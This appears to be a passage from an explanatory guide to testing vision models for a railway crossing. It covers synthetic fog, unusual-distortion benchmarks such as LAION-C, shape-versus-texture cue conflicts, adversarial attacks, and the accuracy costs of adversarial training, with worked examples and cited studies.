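This is 1.7 points here, so the synthetic fog could be anywhere from slightly too easy to more than 6 points too hard. The team can use it to look for failures, but shouldn't yet report its failure rate as an estimate for real fog.

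To check whether failure modes transfer, the team groups the scenes by describable features before looking at the results. Suppose 80 scenes show people in dark clothing, and the model misses 30 of them in synthetic fog and 24 in real fog. Among the other 320 scenes, it also misses 30 in synthetic fog and 24 in real fog. Failure is then four times as likely in the dark-clothing scenes in both kinds of fog. This failure mode transfers well, even though only half of the individual synthetic failures do.

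To check the ranking, the team runs the second supplier's model on the same photographs and sees whether the same model scores higher in clear weather, synthetic fog and real fog. If the clear photographs already give the same ranking as real fog, synthetic fog adds no information about the ranking. Estimating a correlation across models requires many more than two models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89.

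How many scenes are enough? The share of real failures that the synthetic test predicts depends on how many real failures the team has recorded. Estimating it to within 10 points takes about 96 of them, whatever the number of successes. If $e$ is the failure rate in real fog, the team needs roughly

$$n=\frac{96}{e}$$

scenes. This means 800 scenes at a failure rate of 12% and 4,800 at 2%. Narrowing the difference between the two failure rates to within 2 points would take about 1,150 scenes in the example above.

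These numbers assume that the scenes are independent, but all photographs from one morning share the same fog. If $m$ scenes come from each morning and their results have a within-morning correlation of $\lambda$, the team should multiply the number of scenes by $1+(m-1)\lambda$. With 40 scenes per morning and a correlation of 0.05, it needs almost three times as many. The team therefore learns much more from photographing a few scenes on each of twenty mornings than from photographing hundreds on each of two.

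Before comparing synthetic and real fog, the team should write down what result would justify using synthetic fog for each purpose. It might accept synthetic fog for finding failure modes if the same groups of images have unusually high failure rates in both kinds of fog, and for estimating failure rates only if the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points with reasonable certainty. The results apply only to the model, camera and type of fog tested. If the developers later train the model on synthetic fog, its failures on synthetic fog may disappear faster than its failures on real fog, so the team needs to test it on new photographs of real fog before trusting the improvement.

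## When to use deliberately unrealistic tests

A transfer check compares artificial images with real photographs of the same condition, but some test images, such as a cat with elephant skin, have no real counterpart. Researchers give four reasons for using such images: they are new to models trained on web images, they can isolate the cue a model relies on, they may stand in for conditions nobody can foresee, and attackers don't limit themselves to natural images. These can be good reasons to run a test, but a team needs further evidence before treating a failure on it as a risk in use.

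### Distortions that are rare on the web

Noise and blur were unfamiliar to networks trained only on ImageNet. Many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images, including plenty that are blurry, noisy or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for images with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C and found them easily. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model was trained on similar corruptions.

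They designed six distortions to be rare even on the web. They applied each one at five strengths to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs, which gave 131,040 images. They then tested 58 vision models. Nineteen students also classified 600 images each, 11,400 in total, with 2.5 seconds to look at an image and 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives the highest accuracy on each distortion among the 18 models with detailed results, and the highest among the students:

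| Distortion | What the software does | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and squares | 81.0% | 40.4% |
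| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | 98.6% | 63.4% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, though people were far ahead a few years earlier.

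The comparison is convincing only for the last three distortions, because the differences on the first three are too small to show who is better. Each student saw 300 images per distortion, so a score of 55% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Each student also saw only two distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best results of different students, and no single person achieved it. People might also have done better with more time.

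Models and people also make different mistakes. Their agreement stayed below 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical mistakes. At the higher strengths, the stickers hide about 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models guess the class from the visible bits of background. A high score on stickers may therefore not help a railway whose images always have the same track in the background.

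### How unfamiliar the images are

To compare the distorted images with web images, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network converts every image into a list of numbers, so that each collection becomes a cloud of points. If the clouds have centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, which describe their spread, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

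The FID between two sets of image features is 0 when they have the same mean and covariance. Using CLIP features, the FID from LAION's web images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This is good evidence that LAION-C is less familiar, but it doesn't show that the distortions are absent from the web. The FID compares whole collections, and a web collection can contain thousands of photo mosaics without changing its average much. Photo mosaics and glitch art are popular online, and the code for the glitched images was inspired by a program that has been public since 2020.

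Distortions also stop being unfamiliar once a model has trained on them. When Li and colleagues trained one model further on images with these distortions, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. They ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but training sets of recent web pictures may include some of it anyway. A tester who needs unfamiliar images in a few years will probably have to invent new distortions.

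### Whether the scores predict failures in use

Li and colleagues recommend LAION-C as a proxy for how well a model handles unexpected input. They did not compare LAION-C scores with failures in any real application, and no later study appears to have done so.

Differences in the models' general quality would complicate such a study, as they did for synthetic weather. Across the 16 classifiers with both accuracies listed in the LAION-C results, ImageNet and LAION-C accuracy have a correlation of about 0.95. A useful study would therefore have to show that LAION-C predicts failures better than ImageNet accuracy does. Two of the classifiers have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.4% and 85.5%, but score 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. Nobody knows yet whether that gap of about 11 points corresponds to fewer failures on a real camera's strangest images.

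### One surprise as a stand-in for another

Testing on strange distortions helps prepare for surprises only if a model that copes with one also copes with others. The LAION-C results cast doubt on this. BEiT-v2-L and a mid-sized vision transformer have almost the same average accuracy, 47.7% and 47.1%. On geometric shapes, BEiT-v2-L gets 11.8% right and the mid-sized transformer 42.4%, but on stickers BEiT-v2-L leads by 43.8% to 17.6%. Both distortions cover most of the object, so even if the railway correctly predicted that something odd would hide part of a pedestrian, it still wouldn't know which model to buy.

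Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested the same assumption for deliberate attacks. They trained 48 networks, mostly against one type of attack at one strength, and tested them on eight types, including worst-case versions of fog and snow. Their score divides a network's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of networks trained against that attack, so 100 means equally good. The table shows networks trained against changes that alter every pixel by at most a fixed amount:

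| Largest change per pixel in training, out of 255 | Score on the same type of attack | Average score on six other types |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training helped against attacks not used in training, so robustness carries over to some extent. Stronger training improved the score on the training attack, but the average score on the others fell. A tester who had measured only the training attack would have drawn the wrong conclusion about unseen attacks.

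A team that wants to prepare for unforeseen inputs should therefore test several unrelated distortions and report each result separately. The spread of the results is more informative than the average, because a model that fails completely on one distortion in six may also fail completely on a new one.

### Pictures with conflicting cues

A cat in an ordinary photograph has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin.

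If a model gives the shape's class $n_s$ times and the texture's class $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50. Training the network on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81% and made it more robust to most kinds of distortion, though not to blur. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improved robustness to the greater use of shape. But repainting also changes much else about the training images, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) cites another training method that increased shape bias without improving robustness to corruptions.

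The experiment clearly shows that texture can override shape in these networks, but it doesn't show that this preference causes errors on ordinary images, where the two cues agree. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so the ResNet-50 that preferred texture in 78% of the conflicts had made no mistakes on the 160 original photographs.

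### Preference, reliance and errors

To find out whether a model needs a cue, a tester can remove it and see how much accuracy remains. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, smoothed away fine surface detail to reduce texture, and cut images into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and two versions of ResNet-50 kept:

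| Change to the image | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and not on texture. The table is weaker evidence for that ranking than it appears. They found that the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the table left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling may have reduced accuracy more partly because it removed more of the feature it targeted. The result does show that a network with a strong texture preference can lose about half of the texture and still classify most images correctly.

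In the same study, networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. A railway therefore can't assume that its model uses the same cues as an ImageNet classifier.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the shape-bias score is the same for a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%. This can make the score misleading. When they stored a network's numbers with less and less precision, its accuracy fell but its shape bias rose. Tests on a new set of pictures, made to keep both shape and texture clearly recognisable, showed that the network had become worse at using both.

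Many of the original pictures are also hard to interpret, even for people. The texture covers the background as well as the object. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing it from the background raises a network's shape bias as much as training on repainted images does.

Shape bias doesn't consistently predict accuracy even on ordinary photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training and found that those with more shape bias were less accurate. Kim and colleagues compared different network designs on the original cue-conflict images and found the opposite trend. On their new images, a preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons, but they chose classes in which either shape or texture is the most useful clue, so this may not hold for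 other objects.

A conflict test is more informative if the tester knows what the right compromise would be. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an image and a text give slightly different values for the same quantity. If their errors are independent and have standard deviations $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_T$, the best estimate gives the image the weight

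$$w_I=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_T^2}$$

For example, if the text's typical error is twice the image's, the image should get 80% of the weight. All six models tested gave the image more weight when this ideal weighting called for it. An image of a cat with elephant skin has no ideal weighting, because neither "cat" nor "elephant" is a wrong answer.

### What attackers actually do

Most research on attacks uses images that differ from ordinary ones by tiny amounts. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined this literature in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change its pixels only within a small limit. They also looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

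Real attackers have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can draw an image from scratch. To stop a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign, an attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

An attacker may not need to alter any images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. If a model gets 5% of ordinary images wrong, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of finding an error. A defence against tiny changes that raises the ordinary error rate to 10% would increase that chance to 88%. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits on images where they had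 altered only the background, leaving the digits readable. The defended model got every altered image wrong.

Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed with part of this argument. He argued that errors matter more than their number suggests if an attacker can easily find them and repeat them at will. He also argued that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack based on how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

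Like debug tests, attacks can find failures that random testing would almost certainly miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, but that an attacker may still be able to make fail at will.

*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple image edits, made without access to the models, changed the decisions of three commercial content-moderation services. This fits the view that attackers seldom need subtle methods. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that optimised perturbations can make commercial vision-language models misidentify public figures, so such perturbations can also matter outside the laboratory. Both papers describe demonstrations by researchers, and neither measures how often people carry out such attacks.

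For the level crossing, the team should first test a covered lens, because an attacker would need only a ladder to cover it. Changing individual pixels requires access to the video link, and someone with that access could replace the whole picture.

### Tiny perturbations as a research tool

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied tiny perturbations for a different reason. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that adversarial examples arise from "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help predict the class but that people don't notice and that small changes can destroy.

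In their main experiment, roughly, they alter a picture of a dog slightly until a network classifies it as a cat, and save it with the label "cat". They do the same for many other pictures and train a new network on them. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network also classifies ordinary, correctly labelled photographs well, so the faint patterns added by the alterations must contain real information about cats.

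Critics replied that researchers on distribution shift already knew that models pick up superficial patterns and fail when those patterns change. They thought the field had become fixated on tiny perturbations, which are only one of many ways to disrupt such patterns. They added that training against these perturbations can even make a model perform worse in fog. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that models should withstand a much wider range of changes, but said their aim was to learn which features models use and how these differ from the features people use.

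The small size of the perturbation is an advantage for that aim. If people can't see a change that reverses the model's answer, the model must be using something that people don't. The criticism still applies to anyone who uses the same result to predict failures on a real camera.

Non-robust features also do not fully explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as natural ones, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of network weights. A tester can get some indication of which kind an example is by showing the altered image to separately trained models. If they make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be the data they share, and retraining the same network on that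 data is unlikely to remove the mistake.

### What a failure allows a tester to say

| Purpose of the test | What a failure shows | Evidence needed before it counts as a risk in use |
|---|---|---|
| Use images the model has not practised on | The model can't handle this distortion at this strength, although people can | The same kind of failure on unusual photographs from the model's own camera |
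| Isolate a cue | The cue can change the model's answer | Errors on real images in which the cue is missing or misleading, and an estimate of how common those images are |
| Stand in for surprises | The model has at least one weakness outside the list of expected conditions | Failures in recorded incidents or near misses that resemble the test, or proof that the test predicts such failures better than ordinary accuracy does |
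| Prepare for attackers | Someone with the access assumed in the test can cause the error | A plausible attacker with that access and a motive, and a successful trial on the complete system |
| Learn which features a model uses | The model responds to patterns that people don't use | Evidence that the same patterns change in real images and that errors follow |

For an attack, the team doesn't need to know how common the input is in ordinary use, because the attacker decides how often the failure occurs. The team can still give the attack low priority if the attacker has an easier way to cause the same harm.

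Suppose the railway's model classifies a pedestrian as a signpost when software replaces the person's coat with striped metal. This shows the team that texture can override body shape in this model. To find out whether this matters at the crossing, the team could take 100 photographs of volunteers in striped reflective rain capes and 100 of them in ordinary coats. If the model misses the person in 12 of the cape photographs and one of the coat photographs, the failure also occurs with real clothing, and the team should find out how many people wear such capes. If it misses nobody in a cape, the true miss rate for capes could still be as high as about 3%, but the striped-metal picture is no longer a reason to spend more of the test budget on them.

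## What a model loses when it is trained against chosen failures

Suppose the railway skips the trial with rain capes and retrains its model on thousands of pictures of striped-metal pedestrians. The model will probably improve on such pictures, but it may get worse at finding ordinary people in fog, and the team won't notice unless it tests for that.

The worry rests on an argument in four steps:

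1. Test results decide which failures a team trains its model against.
2. A model of a given size and training can't fit every kind of image equally well.
3. Training it harder on some kinds therefore makes it worse on others.
4. If the chosen kinds hardly ever occur in use and the others often do, the model fails more often after the repair than before.

Step 1 describes normal practice, and step 4 follows from step 3 by arithmetic. Step 2 is true of any finite network, but how close a particular network is to its limit is an empirical question. Step 3 is also empirical. A network with spare capacity could learn about striped metal without losing anything, and a network can also get worse for reasons unrelated to its size.

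### Networks that are too small

The most direct evidence for step 2 comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used adversarial training, which looks for the permitted change that most increases the network's error on each training image and then adjusts the network to get the changed image right. If $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $L$ for its loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the permitted changes, training tries to solve

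$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training needs a larger network because it makes the classes harder to separate. Suppose each image is a point on a sheet of paper and a straight line separates two classes. Adversarial training replaces each point with a small square that contains all the image's permitted changes. A line that passed between the points may cut through several squares, so the network needs a more complicated boundary.

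Mądry and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks that could learn to read digits with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against a strong attack. As the networks grew, their loss on attacked images fell.

A larger network lost little accuracy on unaltered digits, scoring 99.2% with ordinary training and 98.8% with adversarial training. After adversarial training, it still got 89.3% right under the strongest attack. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%, even in a network ten times wider than the standard one, and that network got only 45.8% right under attack. The experiment doesn't show whether a still larger network would have closed that gap.

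### The cost in fog

Adversarial training also affects how well a model handles images that nobody attacked. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses spatial frequency to explain which of these images the model handles worse. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as a sky that gradually brightens towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as gravel between the rails.

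They add one wave pattern at a time to the test images and measure the error. If $U_{i,j}$ is the pattern with frequency $(i,j)$, scaled to length 1, the altered image is

$$\tilde{x}=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $v$ sets the strength and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Plotting the error for every frequency gives a map of the network's weak spots.

Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network was very sensitive to noise at every frequency except the lowest. Adversarial training and training with random pixel noise both made it much more robust at the higher frequencies but less robust at the lowest. When they added noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

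Fog and loss of contrast mostly alter low frequencies, so these are the conditions where accuracy should fall. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of four networks with the same design, averaged over five severities for each corruption.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
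| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Severe conditions suffer most. In separate measurements by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 86.8% in the mildest fog and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest. At the harshest loss of contrast, it fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. (Some commentators quote this last pair of figures for fog, which is a mistake.)

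Training with random noise and adversarial training both improve the average score over the 15 corruptions, but both increase failures on the earlier invented mix of 90% clear images, 9% foggy and 1% noisy, with shot noise standing for the last. The ordinary network fails on 4.6% of that mix, the noise-trained one on 8.3% and the adversarially trained one on 14.1%. These are tiny pictures with simulated fog, so the results don't predict failure rates on a railway, but they show that a repair can improve a benchmark score and triple the failures in a plausible mix.

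Yin and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness in fog by training a network on random noise with the same strength as the fog corruption at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. A team that had tested only with the noise would have recorded a success. This is probably the clearest warning in the literature against training on a substitute that matches the real condition in one measurable respect, although the fog here was itself simulated.

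Adversarial training can reduce a model's robustness to changes of scene as well as weather. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that this training can make a model rely more on misleading cues, such as the grass under a horse. The model then does worse when those cues no longer appear with the same objects. When the attacks used in training limited the change to each pixel, this happened only if the misleading cue was larger in scale than the genuine one.

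### Two attacks that no network can resist together

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a case in which a bigger network can't help.

Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label, say, 95% of the time. There are also $d$ weak features, each equal to $y\eta$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, $\eta$ is only 0.02, so a single weak feature is nearly useless. But the sum of all the weak features averages 200 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

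There are two attacks:

- The spread attack may change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.04$. This is too little to flip the strong feature, but it moves the sum of the weak ones by 400 and reverses it.
- The concentrated attack may change the features by 2 in total. That is enough to flip the strong feature, but it hardly moves the sum.

A classifier that uses the strong feature resists the spread attack but fails under the concentrated one, and a classifier that uses the sum does the opposite. No other combination of the features resists both attacks, because a $+1$ example with its weak features reversed follows exactly the same distribution as a $-1$ example with its strong feature reversed. A classifier that labels one correctly must therefore get the other wrong. Its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time.

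This conflict between objectives would remain in a network of any size. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so it doesn't prove that the same conflict exists for photographs.

The conflict was milder in their experiments on CIFAR-10. Separate networks, each trained against one attack, reached 71.0% accuracy against a spread attack and 66.2% against a concentrated one, so a single network that lost nothing could have resisted both on up to 66.2% of images. The best single network they trained resisted both on 61.1%. With only 1,000 test images, a gap of 5 points is moderately convincing by itself, but in a similar experiment on digits, with a spread attack and rotations, the network reached 83.8% out of a possible 91.4%.

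The networks trained against both attacks classified 100% of their training images correctly, so they were large enough to fit the training data, and their problem was generalizing to new images. Ford and colleagues saw the same pattern in a CIFAR-10 network trained on images with strong noise, which reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 77.5% on new ones. On ImageNet, by contrast, their network reached only 65.2% on its training images in the strongest noise. A larger network or longer training might have helped, unless the noise had destroyed too much of the image.

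### Repairs that cost little

The last column of the fog table is the best evidence against a fixed trade-off. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of common edits, improved accuracy on unaltered images and on 14 of the 15 corruptions, the exception being pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast edits because they resemble corruptions in the test. The network that lost 17 points in fog had learned from a narrower set of changes. It was at least as large as the AutoAugment network, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain its loss.

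They also trained networks on all the corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. For 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way, accuracy was higher than with ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images averaged 95.5%, a loss of only 0.8 points. Some of these gains were easy because the corruptions are similar. Training on shot noise, for example, also prepares a network for speckle noise. Fog resembles fewer of the other corruptions, and accuracy on it improved by just 0.6 points.

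Step 3 looks much weaker for broad training than for narrow training, given these results and Mintun and colleagues' finding that dissimilar augmentations did little harm. More data can help too, although the extra 300 million images used to train NoisyStudent added little effective robustness.

Studies of larger models support the same conclusion. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on six kinds of altered image, including geometric masks, corruptions and artistic renditions. The rate at which alterations turned correct answers into wrong ones fell by about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more data, so the two figures partly measure the same effect. DINOv2-G, trained on a carefully selected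 collection, had the lowest rate, 10.3%, even though some of the models that came closest to it were trained on about 155 times as many images.

These comparisons show that larger models are usually more robust, but not that they lose less from a given repair. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It trained models of three sizes against one kind of attack, then tested them on unaltered images, three kinds of attack and common corruptions. The best large model (80–90 million adjustable numbers, or parameters) averaged 66% over all conditions and six datasets, compared with 55% for the best medium-sized model and 53% for the best small one (5–10 million parameters).

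The study also measured how closely results in one condition followed results in another. Ignoring sign, the average correlation was 0.61 for small models, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.85 for large ones. A strong trade-off would raise these averages as much as shared improvement would, so they don't show that small models must choose between conditions while large ones can improve on all of them. The pattern also didn't hold on one of the six datasets, where small models had the highest figure.

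### Whether the old trade-offs persist

Training a model against worst-case attacks trades accuracy for robustness, and *S2O* (2026) still calls this trade-off a fundamental challenge. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of models hardened against attacks. Their robustness averaged over several types of attack was 12.3 points lower than against the usual type, and their worst-case robustness was 23.5 points lower. The models are specialized for the usual type of attack, but the comparison doesn't show that their training made them less robust to other attacks than an ordinary model.

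*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses between them for each image. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it resisted all three types of attack on 39.7% of images, compared with 37.5% and 35.8% for two earlier methods. It also beat both methods on unaltered images and against each attack separately, so the earlier methods had not reached a fixed limit on performance. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 73.6%, and the 34-point gap between accuracy with and without attacks exists mostly because the attacks are hard. Measuring the trade-off between resisting different attacks would require comparing the model with separate specialists for each attack, as Tramèr and Boneh did.

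The conflict may also be one-sided. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared 21 attacks on CIFAR-10. Training against tiny pixel changes helped against most types of visible alteration, while training against most types of visible alteration made the model more vulnerable to tiny changes. However, the starting model had already been trained against tiny changes, so its robustness to them had the most room to fall.

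Large pretrained models can also lose much of their ordinary accuracy. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports the results of adversarially training CLIP, a model that links images and text, on a reduced version of ImageNet. On satellite photographs, three versions of this training raised accuracy under a weak attack from almost zero to between 11% and 13%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 42.6% to between 16% and 21%. A method that leaves the network unchanged and adds a counteracting change to each incoming image reached 20.2% under attack and 53.5% without one. If an attacker who knows about this defence can't get around it, the network was large enough to do better on both measures, and the narrow retraining caused the loss.

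Recent results are more encouraging for ordinary disturbances. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that six large models from OpenAI and Meta were generally sensitive to common edits such as compression and brightness changes. Further training made them more robust without making them less useful for other tasks. *RobustVLA* (2025) trained a robot-control model against a range of disturbances and improved its results on all 17 tested, by 14.0% on average, with no loss in undisturbed conditions. Removing the component that balances training between disturbances lowered results by 7.3%, so the choice of mix produced much of the gain.

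Size alone doesn't make models more robust to natural perturbations. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), larger vision-language models changed their answers under these perturbations at least as often as smaller ones. As the models grew, perturbations caused more errors but also corrected more wrong answers.

The old trade-offs therefore persist when a team trains against strong attacks or a narrow set of changes, but they matter much less when the team trains a large model on a broad and balanced mix. These encouraging results come mostly from large models, and the computer beside a level crossing may only have room for a small one.

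### Separating size from other limits

When a repair makes a model worse in fog, the team needs to know why, because the remedies differ. A larger model costs more to run on site, while more photographs cost staff time. At least four limits could be responsible:

| Limit | Typical sign | What should reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The model makes many errors even on its training images | A larger model |
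| Data | It fits its training images but fails on new ones | More images, or more varied ones |
| Training time | Its errors are still falling when training stops | More training steps |
| Conflicting objectives | Gains in one condition bring losses in another, whatever the team adds | A different choice of what to train against |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one step of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, so a team with limited computing power can easily stop training too soon. Too little data can also limit the results, even when a model is trained against several attacks at once. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that more training images reduced errors on both unaltered and attacked images.

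The accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust may be small. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) calculates this loss for an ideal robust classifier in a simplified setting. In the worst case, it grows with the square of the permitted change to the input, so halving a small change cuts the loss to about a quarter. Models trained with practical methods usually lose more accuracy than this.

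To tell the limits apart, the team can repeat the same repair at several model sizes, for instance 5, 20, 80 and 320 million parameters. At each size $N$ it trains one model with the repair and one without, and measures both in every condition $c$. The cost of the repair is

$$K_c(N)=e_c^{\text{repaired}}(N)-e_c^{\text{ordinary}}(N)$$

where $e_c$ is the failure rate. The unrepaired model of the same size is essential, because larger models tend to fail less often anyway. If the repair adds 6 points to the failure rate in fog at the smallest size, 3 at the next and almost nothing at the largest, size explains most of the loss. If it adds 6 points at every size, the team should look elsewhere.

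The team then repeats the comparison with twice as many images, twice as many training steps, and both. That makes 32 training runs, or 96 if each is run three times. Changing one thing at a time would take fewer runs but could mislead, since a larger model may only show its advantage with more data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that efficient adversarial training increases model size and data at about the same rate. If the loss remains in every combination, that suggests the objectives conflict, though it could also mean that the team didn't increase anything far enough.

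If striped-metal pictures replace half the ordinary ones in training, the repaired model may get worse just because it sees fewer ordinary pictures, which would spoil the experiment. The team should add the striped-metal pictures without removing any ordinary ones.

None of the vision studies above makes all these comparisons. Mądry and colleagues varied model size but tested only on unaltered and attacked images, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes only adversarially trained models. The closest precedent, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), studied text. It repeated one adversarial training procedure on models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved.

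### Retesting after a repair

Few teams can afford 96 training runs, but every team can check whether a particular repair did more good than harm. It tests the old and new models on the same images, including conditions it did not try to repair, and weights each change by exposure, the share of real use in which the condition occurs. If $p_c$ is the exposure, the failure rate in use changes by

$$\Delta R=\sum_c p_c\,\big(e_c^{\text{new}}-e_c^{\text{old}}\big)$$

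In this invented example, the railway has trained its model against noise in dark images:

| Condition | Exposure | Failures before | Failures after | Effect on the overall rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 1.0% | 1.2% | +0.14 |
| Clear night | 24% | 2.0% | 2.1% | +0.02 |
| Fog | 5% | 12.0% | 16.0% | +0.20 |
| Noisy night | 1% | 30.0% | 10.0% | −0.20 |
| All conditions | 100% | 2.08% | 2.24% | +0.16 |

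The repair removed two thirds of the failures it targeted, but the model now fails more often overall. The additional failures in fog are enough to cancel the benefit. The failure rate rose very little on clear days, but because most trains pass on clear days, this adds almost as many failures as the rise in fog.

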